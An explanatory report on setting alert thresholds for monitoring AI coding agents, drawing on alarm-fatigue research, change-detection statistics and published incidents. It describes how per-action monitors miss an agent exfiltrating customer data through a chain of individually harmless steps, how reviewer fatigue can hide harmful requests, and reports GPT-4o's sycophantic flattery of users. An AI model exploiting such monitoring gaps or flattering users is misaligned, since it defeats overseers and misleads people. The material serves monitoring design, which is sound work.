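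Nobody has measured the inverted U in people. Turan says that it follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and a reviewer who never tired would do best when asked about everything. An escalation rate of 64% is also not a sensible target for a real system. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, whereas in the 10,000-session example, escalating 64% would mean 6,400 reviews a day to find ten unsafe sessions.

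The tester study allows a rough check of premise 4 for permission prompts. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and the developer catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the guardrail prompts the developer about all 100, the developer stops the dangerous command 11% of the time. If it prompts only about the 50 that a monitor rates riskiest, and the dangerous command is among them, the developer stops it 17% of the time. The shorter list is safer if the monitor includes the dangerous command at least 65% of the time. A decent monitor could do that, so the premise is plausible here. But shorter lists would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped by at most six percentage points, and the developer would still miss at least 83% of them.

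Turan also tested how far reviewers agree on what is dangerous. The reviewers were language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, and each labelled all 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. This shows how much the labels depend on a reviewer's tolerance for risk, but it doesn't measure how much real reviewers disagree, because the models were instructed to differ. By the pragmatic reviewer's labels, only 38 actions would count as dangerous, compared with 83 by Turan's, and many of the alerts that Turan counts as correct would be false alarms.

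The same fatigue could help somebody hide a harmful request among many routine ones, which is another reason to keep routine requests few.

### Ways around the limit

In Turan's model, a company can prevent reviewer fatigue by hiring more reviewers. If each reviewer could check 50 actions before tiring, three people could share 125 actions, about 42 each, without tiring, and escalating everything would be best. Adding reviewers works for alerts that any trained reviewer can judge, but it works less well for permission prompts, because the developer who gave the agent its task may be the only person who knows whether a command fits that task.

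Breaks and rotation could restore attention without extra staff. Turan's formula leaves out recovery, so it overstates the problem for reviewers who can rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both breaks and rotation, along with shifts that divide long or high-stakes monitoring among several people. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge staff. But rest can at best make a tired reviewer as good as a fresh one, and fresh testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

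Better displays might improve on that figure, since a person can't judge a command whose effects are hidden. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. The user sees a list of what the agent actually changed and accepts or rejects the changes at the end. The system interrupts the user only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to judge.

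This replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which helps only if the user reads the final list. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that tools are enough. They argue that people rarely study explanations in detail, that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session.

Automatic blocking is the most serious objection, because a classifier doesn't tire. A company can have the classifier check every action and send only the doubtful ones to people, so it doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing little. The results on the planted commands support this approach for clearly dangerous actions. But people then get the cases that are hardest to classify, and they get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983,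 which is that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

### When hospitals widened their alarm limits

Hospitals have tried to reduce alarms during actual patient care. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, covered 24 studies of alarm characteristics and eight of attempts to reduce alarms, all published by April 2015. The share of alarms that needed any action ranged from less than 1% to 36%, depending on the ward.

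Only two of the studies compared the number of alarms with how fast nurses responded. In one, nurses took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but the researchers found no link between response time and false alarms in particular. In the other, at a children's hospital, nurses responded more slowly the more unnecessary alarms there had been in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain both results, but so could nurses being busier when there were more alarms.

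*Monitor alarm fatigue* (Graham and Cvach, 2010) describes one of the best-known attempts to reduce alarms. Nurses learned to set limits for each patient instead of relying on the defaults, and the hospital changed the default settings and wrote a policy on monitors. Critical alarms fell by 43%. The pilot took place on one 15-bed unit, according to the patient-safety organisation ECRI, and the baseline was about a year old. It is unclear whether anyone tracked harm to patients. Paine and colleagues write in one part of their review that Graham and Cvach reported no adverse outcomes, and in another that they reported no safety outcomes.

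Whalen and colleagues (2014) reported a larger drop in alarms at Boston Medical Center. According to ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, audible alarms on a heart ward fell from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000 during a six-week trial, with no negative effect on patient safety. The hospital lowered the limit for a slow heart rate from 50 beats a minute to 45 and raised the limit for a fast one from 120 to 130.

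The wider limits were only part of the reason for the improvement. The hospital also replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day, which reduced false readings, and turned some audible warnings into silent messages on the screen. Heart-rate alarms that used to stop by themselves now sounded until a nurse either treated the patient or, with a second nurse's agreement, adjusted the limits so that the same false alarm would not return. Each remaining alarm therefore got more attention, which may have mattered as much as the change in the number of alarms.

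Only one randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review tested wider limits alone. On a ward for patients recovering from anaesthesia, lowering the blood-oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but significantly more patients had low oxygen. Nurses had probably been using the earlier alarm to help patients before their oxygen fell further. The trial's researchers also estimated that a 15-second alarm delay would have removed about as many alarms, but with the risk that a sudden, severe drop would be detected later.

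A hospital that combined wide limits and delays with monitoring for all high-risk patients had fewer emergencies and fewer transfers to intensive care. Many of those patients presumably had no continuous monitor before, so the result is good evidence that a wide band can be better than no monitor, but little evidence on whether it is better than a narrow one.

### Later studies and the problem of rare harm

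More recent work has found similar reductions. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit that cut self-resolving oxygen alarms by 64% using new limits, delays and a more sensitive probe, and reported no harm. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care, includes a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% reduced unnecessary alarms by 43%, also without reported harm.

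*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* uses past alarms to estimate how many might have been avoided with slightly wider limits or a ten-second delay. The effect of each change depends on what the monitor measures.

| Alarm | Wider limit | Ten-second delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen (limit from 90% to 88%) | 30% fewer | 42% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Low blood pressure (80 to 75 mmHg) | 68% fewer | 11% fewer | 72% fewer |
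| Slow heart rate (40 to 35 beats a minute) | 8% fewer | 55% fewer | 97% fewer |

The study calls these figures hypothetical maximums whose safety is debatable, because the records don't show which readings would later have crossed the wider limit.

Fewer alarms may not mean less fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot project in intensive care in which changing the default alarm settings and giving staff standard training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. A participant in the *Roundtable Discussion* held by AAMI, a medical-technology association, said that hospitals had no way to measure alarm fatigue and didn't know for sure that reducing alarms would reduce it.

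A small study with no reported harm also doesn't show that a change is safe. A 15-bed unit, the size of Graham and Cvach's, would have 630 patient-days in a six-week trial like Boston's if every bed were full. If the staff saw no serious missed events in that time, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 210 patient-days. A rate that high would still mean about 26 such events a year on that unit.

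Comparing event rates before and after the change doesn't solve this. Suppose that a serious event goes unnoticed once in every 1,000 patient-days before the hospital widens its limits, and that the wider limits double the rate. Over six weeks, the unit would have a 28% chance of having no such event at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 23,500 patient-days before the change and the same number after it, or more than four years for each period. Over that time, changes in staff, patients and equipment could hide the effect or imitate it. A ward with tens of thousands of alarms a week can measure a large reduction in alarms within days, so the benefit of wider limits becomes clear long before any increase in missed events.

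Hospitals have a good chance of finding out about a miss, because someone will usually notice when a patient gets worse. A company that widened the tolerance band on its coding agents would see the saved review time in the first day's figures, but might never learn of the extra misses.

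## Gradual drift inside a tolerance band

A company that never learns of individual misses is unlikely to notice that they are becoming more common. How long drift stays inside a tolerance band depends on the width of the band, what the monitor compares each reading with, and whether it stores earlier readings.

### Four patterns of change

The examples here use a daily metric, such as the average risk score of an agent's commands, and express changes as multiples of the metric's normal day-to-day standard deviation.

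In a *sudden jump*, the metric rises by, say, four standard deviations overnight, perhaps because the company switched to a new model. Most bands catch this within a day or two. In a *sustained small shift*, the metric rises by one standard deviation and stays there. About one normal day in six is at least that high, so no single day stands out. In a *slow ramp*, the metric rises a little every day, for example by 0.02 standard deviations, and no obvious event marks the start.

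A fourth pattern may not show up in a daily metric. Suppose an agent copies a customer table into a test folder, compresses the folder, and uploads the file to an outside server that the developer has approved for test data. Each action is acceptable and gets a low risk score, but together they send customer data out of the company. Adding up the scores would not help much, because a long run of harmless commands could have the same total. To catch this, a monitor has to track effects across actions, such as which data the agent has copied and where the copies went.

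### What a wide band costs in days

The *average run length* is the mean number of readings before an alert. Engineers report it separately for stable and changed processes. A long run is good when the process is stable, because every alert is then false, but after a change a short run is better.

If daily readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a fixed band's average run length, or mean wait for an alert, is one divided by the daily chance of an alert. With a band of three standard deviations either side of the mean, a stable metric triggers an alert on 0.27% of days, or once every 370 days on average. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper threshold is only two standard deviations away. The daily chance of an alert rises to 2.3%, and the mean wait falls to 44 days.

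| Band, in standard deviations either side | Mean days to a false alarm | Mean days to find a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 370 | 44 |
| 4 | 15,800 | 741 |

A team that widens its band from three to four standard deviations avoids about one false alarm a year, but it will typically take two years to notice a small shift it would have found in six weeks. With a three-standard-deviation band, requiring two crossings in a row before an alarm would lengthen the time to notice that shift from 44 days to more than five years.

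A fixed band catches the slow ramp more easily because the drift keeps growing. At 0.02 standard deviations a day, the ramp sets off the middle band after about 58 days on average, when the metric has risen by about 1.2 standard deviations.

### Adding up small deviations

A monitor with a fixed band compares each reading with the threshold and then discards it. A *cumulative-sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of deviations, so many small ones in the same direction eventually trigger an alert.

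The rule follows from asking how strongly a reading favours drift over no drift. Let the metric have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when it is stable, and a mean of δ after a shift. The evidence from one reading, *x*, is the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two bell curves at *x*:

ln[f(x after the shift) / f(x when stable)] = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δ(x − δ/2).

A reading x is evidence for the shift if it is above δ/2, halfway between the two means, and evidence against it if it is below. Evidence from independent readings adds up, so the chart can sum x − δ/2 over the readings.

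Nobody knows when the shift began, so the chart uses whichever starting day makes the case for a shift strongest. If the total up to yesterday was negative, including those days would only weaken the case, so the chart drops them and starts again from zero. This gives the rule

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alert when Sₜ > h.

The *allowance*, k, is δ/2, where δ is the shift to detect, measured in standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5. The limit is h. A second total, with the signs reversed, is for detecting downward shifts.

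Suppose ten daily readings, in standard deviations above the normal mean, are 0.4, 1.2, 0.9, −0.3, 1.6, 1.1, 1.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.8. None crosses even the narrowest band in the table above. A running total that adds each reading minus an allowance of 0.5, and resets to zero whenever it would go negative, is 0, 0.7, 1.1, 0.3, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 3.2, 4.2 and 5.5. If the chart's limit is 5, it triggers an alert on the tenth day.

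With those settings, and monitoring for shifts in both directions, the chart gives a false alarm about every 465 days and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 days. The fixed band of three standard deviations gives slightly more false alarms and takes 44 days to detect the same shift.

| Size of lasting shift, in standard deviations | Mean days to an alert, fixed band of 3 | Mean days to an alert, cumulative sum |
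|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster than the fixed band and large ones slightly more slowly. A team can run both, but will then get a false alarm roughly every 200 days. The cumulative sum's advantage is smaller for the ramp of 0.02 a day. Ignoring noise, the total starts to grow after day 25, when the metric passes the allowance, and reaches the limit on day 47. Noise usually brings the alert forward by a few days. The fixed band takes 58 days on average.

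An *exponentially weighted moving average* is an alternative that many people find easier to read, because it stays in the units of the original metric. Each day, the chart updates

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁.

If λ is 0.1, today's reading has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. Each reading's weight shrinks gradually, rather than falling suddenly to zero as it would in an ordinary averaging window. The average has a standard deviation of √[λ/(2 − λ)], or 0.23 when λ is 0.1, so the thresholds can be much closer to the mean than for single readings. Thresholds at about 0.65 either side give a false alarm every 500 days and detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 days, almost the same as the cumulative sum.

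Both charts need a good estimate of the normal mean. A mean calculated from 30 days of data is typically wrong by about 0.18 standard deviations. An error of that size would increase the cumulative sum's false alarms from one every 465 days to one every 220 or so, because it would affect the chart in the same way as a small, permanent shift. Correlation between days also causes false alarms, as it does with a persistence rule, because a busy week can push the total up much as real drift would.

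### The shortest possible delay

There is a limit to how much better statistics can help. In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden proved that for any detection rule with a mean of γ readings between false alarms, the mean delay in the worst case is at least about

(ln γ) / I

when γ is large. Here I is the average evidence that one reading provides after the change. For a bell curve that shifts by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2, so the minimum delay is about 2(ln γ)/δ².

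A rule that accumulates evidence can therefore reduce false alarms with little added delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 4.6 days. Small shifts take much longer to detect, because halving δ quadruples the minimum delay.

Lorden's formula leaves out a constant, so it overstates the delay at ordinary settings. For a cumulative sum that detects only increases and gives a false alarm about every 930 days, the formula gives a delay of 13.7 days for a shift of one standard deviation, but the actual delay is about 10 days. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum if the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known, so about 10 days is the minimum under those conditions.

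A team that needs a faster alert has to accept more false alarms or use a less noisy metric. Halving the metric's day-to-day noise would turn a shift of one standard deviation into a shift of two, so the same chart would detect it in four days instead of ten. The team could reduce noise by averaging more sessions or by tracking only the kinds of command where it expects trouble.

### A baseline that moves with the drift

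All of these charts measure deviations from a fixed mean. Many dashboards instead compare today's value with a recent average, often over the previous 30 days, so that staff don't have to update the baseline whenever the work changes. A moving baseline can hide gradual drift almost completely.

Suppose again that the metric rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day. The 30-day average covers days that are one to 30 days old, so their mean age is 15.5 days. Once the rise has lasted 30 days, today's expected value is 15.5 × 0.02, or 0.31 standard deviations, above that average. The gap then stops growing, because the average rises as fast as the metric. After 100 days, the metric is two standard deviations above its original level but still only 0.31 above the 30-day average.

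With thresholds three standard deviations from the moving baseline, the chance of an alert during those 100 days is about 35%. A stable metric would have a 27% chance of a false alarm in the same period, so an alert would be only weak evidence of drift. With thresholds the same distance from the original mean, the chance of an alert is 98%.

The moving baseline catches sudden jumps, as long as someone responds before the high readings enter the average. It also adjusts to harmless changes. If a company starts using its agents for database maintenance, the average risk score may rise permanently for good reasons, and a fixed reference would trigger alerts until somebody changed it. A longer lag keeps some of this flexibility without hiding the ramp. If the monitor used a 30-day average that ended 90 days earlier, the expected gap would be 105.5 × 0.02, or about 2.1 standard deviations.

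With an *acceptance control chart*, the team states in advance how far the mean can move without causing harm, and the chart alerts only when there is good evidence that it has moved further. R. A. Freund proposed such charts in 1957 for factories where the product could vary a little without becoming defective.

For example, a team might accept any mean up to one standard deviation above the original level, but want a 90% chance of an alert at each check if the mean reaches two. It also wants at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check while the mean is acceptable. Single readings are too noisy for this. The number of readings to average is

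n = [(3.09 + 1.28) / (2 − 1)]², or about 19,

where 3.09 and 1.28 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two error rates. Rounding up to 20 days, the alert threshold for the average is 1 + 3.09/√20, or about 1.7.

This chart is designed to allow the first 50 days of movement on the ramp of 0.02 a day. The team has to base the permitted zone on a judgement about harm, as it would a specification limit. If the team instead bases it on how far the metric has moved in the past, earlier drift becomes part of what the chart allows.

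### Tests that alert only when risk rises too far

Recent work on machine learning uses the same idea. A model's inputs change constantly after release, and most of these changes are harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore raise an alert only when a test indicates that the model's *risk*, such as its error rate, has risen by more than a stated tolerance.

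The test compares two estimates. Before release, the team measures the model's error rate on labelled examples and calculates an upper bound on the true rate. After release, it calculates a lower bound on the average error rate so far, updating this bound as new labels arrive. An alert follows when

lower bound since release > upper bound before release + tolerance.

In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the tolerance was 5 percentage points and, with 1,000 examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. If the measured rate had been 10%, the test would have alerted only once the lower bound after release passed about 17.5%. The test's effective band is therefore wider than the stated tolerance, especially when labels are scarce.

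An ordinary confidence bound limits the chance of error for a single check at a time fixed in advance, so it doesn't work if a team checks after every new label. Each check adds another chance of error, and Podkopaev and Ramdas show that the false-alarm rate quickly exceeds its intended level. They use bounds that hold at all times at once, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen figure. To turn such a test into a continuous detector, a team can start a new copy at every reading. By a result of Lorden's, if each copy has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 100 readings.

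The method was tested on a small network that recognised handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate beyond this tolerance, although it looked harmless to a person. A monitor for unusual images might have flagged the wrong distortions.

#### The average since release

When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average risk since release, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate, the limit is 10%, and the error rate suddenly rises to 25%. The average passes 10% after another 34 days if the rise comes 100 days after release, and after another 334 days if it comes 1,000 days after release. Allowing for statistical uncertainty would make both delays longer. If the risk instead rises steadily from release, the average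 rises only half as far as the current risk.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their method bets repeatedly that the risk is above the limit. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies that wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε) after each reading, where z is the loss, ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. It raises an alert when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at or below δ.

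With a limit of 10% and a fixed λ of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the bets break even on average. At 30%, the wealth typically reaches 10, the alert level for a δ of 10%, in about 15 readings.

A long good record still delays detection. A hundred correct answers in a row would leave the test with almost no wealth, and it would need nearly 150 extra readings at a 30% error rate to recover. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by not betting while the past error rate is below the limit, but that rate takes time to rise, and they report that changes later in the record take longer to detect. Using only a recent window of readings speeds up the response, but it gives a few misleading readings more influence, which can cause false alarms.

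In every version, larger problems are easier to find. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that its method's expected detection delay is shorter when the harmful increase in risk is larger.

#### When labels are scarce or the model keeps changing

All of these tests need someone to check whether the model was right, which for a coding agent may mean reading a whole session. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer labels because a second model judges most cases. The method uses a small set of true labels to estimate the second model's average error and correct for it.

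In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, and the researchers introduced harder ones from step 200. By default, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels. The extra model brought the alarm forward by about 30 steps, but it still came about 220 steps after the risk passed the tolerated level and 300 after the harder questions began. With a stronger model as the second judge, the alarm came at about step 450.

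Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, study models that keep adjusting themselves to new data without any labels. Their test uses the model's own uncertainty as a substitute for its errors, and compares the adjusted model's risk with that of the original model. If the comparison were only with the previous day's version, a model that adjusts itself a little every day could get steadily worse without being detected. The method depends on uncertainty remaining a fair guide to errors. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on images with gradually increasing noise, it raised no alarm during the experiment, while both methods that used true labels did.

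*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores a language model's answer step by step and raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold. On mathematics problems, it flagged wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than more complex sequential tests that accumulate evidence across steps. But it ignores how the scores change over the course of an answer. Its limit on false alarms holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones used to set the threshold, so drift in users' requests could invalidate that limit without causing an alert.

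These tests don't identify the cause of a rise in risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model that separates an AI system's fast, everyday behaviour from slowly changing risks in its data, hardware and software. They prove results under stated assumptions, but acknowledge that it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone which component is responsible.

### How much lost reliability people notice

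An operator might notice drift without a chart. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an experiment at Tsinghua University to measure how far reliability must drop before people report it.

Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each completed 12 scenarios. A training phase of at least 60 trials showed them how reliable the aid was, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable.

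From these reports, Tan and colleagues estimated the loss at which half of the participants would have pressed the button.

| Trials completed | Loss needed, aid initially 75% reliable | Loss needed, aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

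The experiment included no drops larger than 10 points, so the figures above 10 are extrapolations. The difference between the two aids was statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials, when people needed a larger drop before they reported the aid that had started out more reliable. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability makes people more likely to dismiss errors as chance.

The low figure for the 75% aid reflects a greater willingness to report failures, not better detection. Under the fitted model, when nothing had changed, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials with the 75% aid and a 9% chance with the 90% aid. After a loss of 5 points, the chances were 68% and 55%. People were therefore better at telling a real loss from no loss with the 90% aid (d′ of about 1.5) than with the 75% aid (about 1.0).

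This is partly because a drop from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15, which is easier to notice than a rise from 25 to 30. Someone who counted errors perfectly and knew the original rate would have a d′ of about 1.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. This rough comparison suggests that participants used the evidence quite well and were limited mainly by the small number of trials.

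Operators of AI agents have a harder task than the participants, who knew that reliability might fall and checked every output. A developer who properly checked five of an agent's results a day would need 20 working days to reach 100 trials, with other work in between. The developer would also have to remember how often the agent made mistakes a month earlier, without a training phase in which to learn that rate. A tally of checked results and errors would remove the need to remember.

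### Three cases from AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of problems that their checks did not catch in time. Both companies had an interest in how they explained the failures, but the accounts include some unflattering details.

#### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

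OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users saw a sudden jump in sycophancy, but the development process resembled the fourth pattern, in which individually acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result.

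The main problem was the choice of metric. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, so no band on their scores, however narrow, would reliably have caught it. The company also ran tests with a small number of users, using measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such tests, so they shared a weakness with the new reward. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first post on the incident, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

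Some expert testers also warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the formal evaluations and user tests looked good. The testers had not specifically identified sycophancy, so their concern would have been hard to weigh. OpenAI later said that the decision was wrong and that it would let such judgements block a release even when the numbers looked good.

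#### Anthropic's quality problems, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic says it found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback and began to investigate only in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

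Anthropic's status page, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), reports that a bug affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August until a fix on 4 September. The percentage affected stayed small for more than three weeks, then grew from 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent more of them to unsuitable servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

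The band in this case was informal. It was the level of complaints that staff regarded as normal, and it was too wide to catch a change of this size. The complaints contained a real signal, but it was too weak to stand out on any one day.

In an invented example, a company normally gets 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and a bug raises the average to 110. A fixed band of three standard deviations would take about 100 days to give an alert, while the cumulative-sum chart described above would take about three weeks. Real complaint counts would be less regular, because one person's post can prompt many others to complain.

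The company's internal measurements may also have tracked the wrong thing. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Besides the misdirected requests, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes chose worse responses than it should have. A few ruined answers, like the deleted database in the dashboard example, can leave a daily average of overall quality almost unchanged. Counting the answers with visibly broken text would reveal that fault much sooner.

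#### OpenAI's move to monitoring sequences, July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training for long tasks and added trajectory-level monitoring, which examines a sequence of actions as a whole. It then restored limited access.

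OpenAI says that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss them. The checks therefore covered single actions when they should have covered series of actions. A narrower band would have flagged more single actions, but it would not have shown where a series of acceptable actions was leading.

A trajectory-level monitor still needs a threshold, and it must raise the alert before an irreversible step. In the customer data example, a warning after the upload would help the investigation but come too late to prevent the leak.

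### When people's own limits move

People can change what they regard as normal even when the written threshold stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster.

The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was not supposed to damage. Engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981, and again after several later ones. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and started from that conclusion when judging the next case, so they came to see damage they had once not expected as normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and all seven crew members died.

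Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it, and a baseline that moves this way hides gradual drift. The safe flights also seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. But even if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe launches in a row, the number that preceded Challenger's last flight.

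OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic update doesn't fit Vaughan's description because it was a single misjudgement, but the permission rules that developers write for coding agents might. A developer who approves an upload to one outside server may find the next such request less unusual, and eventually write a rule that allows all such uploads. Each harmless upload makes the rule look safer, though none tested what would happen if the agent chose the wrong file.

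A written limit alone does not prevent this. In 1985, NASA formally made the seal problem a constraint on launches, and a manager then waived it before each later flight. A company could record each exception to its limits and chart their number against a fixed reference, as it would any other metric that might drift.

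## Graded, staged and changing thresholds

A limit that managers waive before every launch no longer works as a threshold, because they are deciding case by case. Engineers have more orderly ways to avoid choosing between one narrow band and one wide one. A monitor can show the operator how likely each alert is to be real, alerts can go through an automatic check before a person sees them, or the threshold can change with the operator's workload and the monitor's reliability.

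### Alerts that come in grades

An ordinary, or binary, alarm is either on or off. A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, each indicating a different chance that the event is real. Colcombe's review of earlier research traces the argument for such alarms to Woods (1995), who wanted people to be able to judge whether an alert was worth the interruption before they left their current task.

In the 10,000-session example, the middle band raises 109 alerts a day, of which 8% are real on average. These include the 17 alerts that the wide band would also have raised. Grading the alerts, with those 17 in red and the others in amber, shows the operator two groups with very different chances of being real.

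| Grade | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (above the wide band's threshold) | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Amber (between the two thresholds) | 2 | 90 | 2% |

A reviewer with six hours a day and ten minutes for each alert can examine 36 alerts. The reviewer finds about three unsafe sessions by taking ungraded alerts in the order they arrive, but about 7.4 by taking all the red alerts from the same monitor and then 19 amber ones. Sorting the alerts by score once they are all in would work as well, but a grade is available as soon as an alert arrives, so it also helps with approval requests that hold up an agent.

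Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared binary and likelihood alarms while participants also worked on another task. With the likelihood alarm, participants reported more trust, complied more with alerts, and did better on both tasks. Letting participants check alerts against the raw data helped them handle alerts better with both alarms, but it made their other work worse only with the binary alarm. The best results came from combining graded alerts with the chance to check them.

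### Why grading did not help the pilots

The four cockpit experiments in Colcombe's dissertation also tested graded alerts, with much less success. Besides the red "conflict" alert, the graded version had an amber "traffic" alert for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit. The table compares the graded version with the on-off alert.

| Pilots' other task | Response to conflicts with graded alerts | Other task with graded alerts |
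|---|---|---|
| Steering, wider band | No overall difference | Worse (mean error 282, against 265) |
| Steering, narrower band | No overall difference | No difference |
| Arithmetic, numbers spoken | Slower (8.5 seconds, against 7.4) | No overall difference |
| Arithmetic, numbers on screen | Slower (8.4 seconds, against 7.1) | No difference |

In all four experiments, the pilots responded more slowly to amber alerts than to red ones, with means of 13.2 and 9.6 seconds in the second experiment. Colcombe did not find that this delay had the expected benefit for their other work. The pilots steered no better during amber alerts than when the on-off alert announced the same aircraft. Grading also didn't remove the drawback of the lower threshold, since the small cry-wolf delay described earlier appeared mainly with graded alerts.

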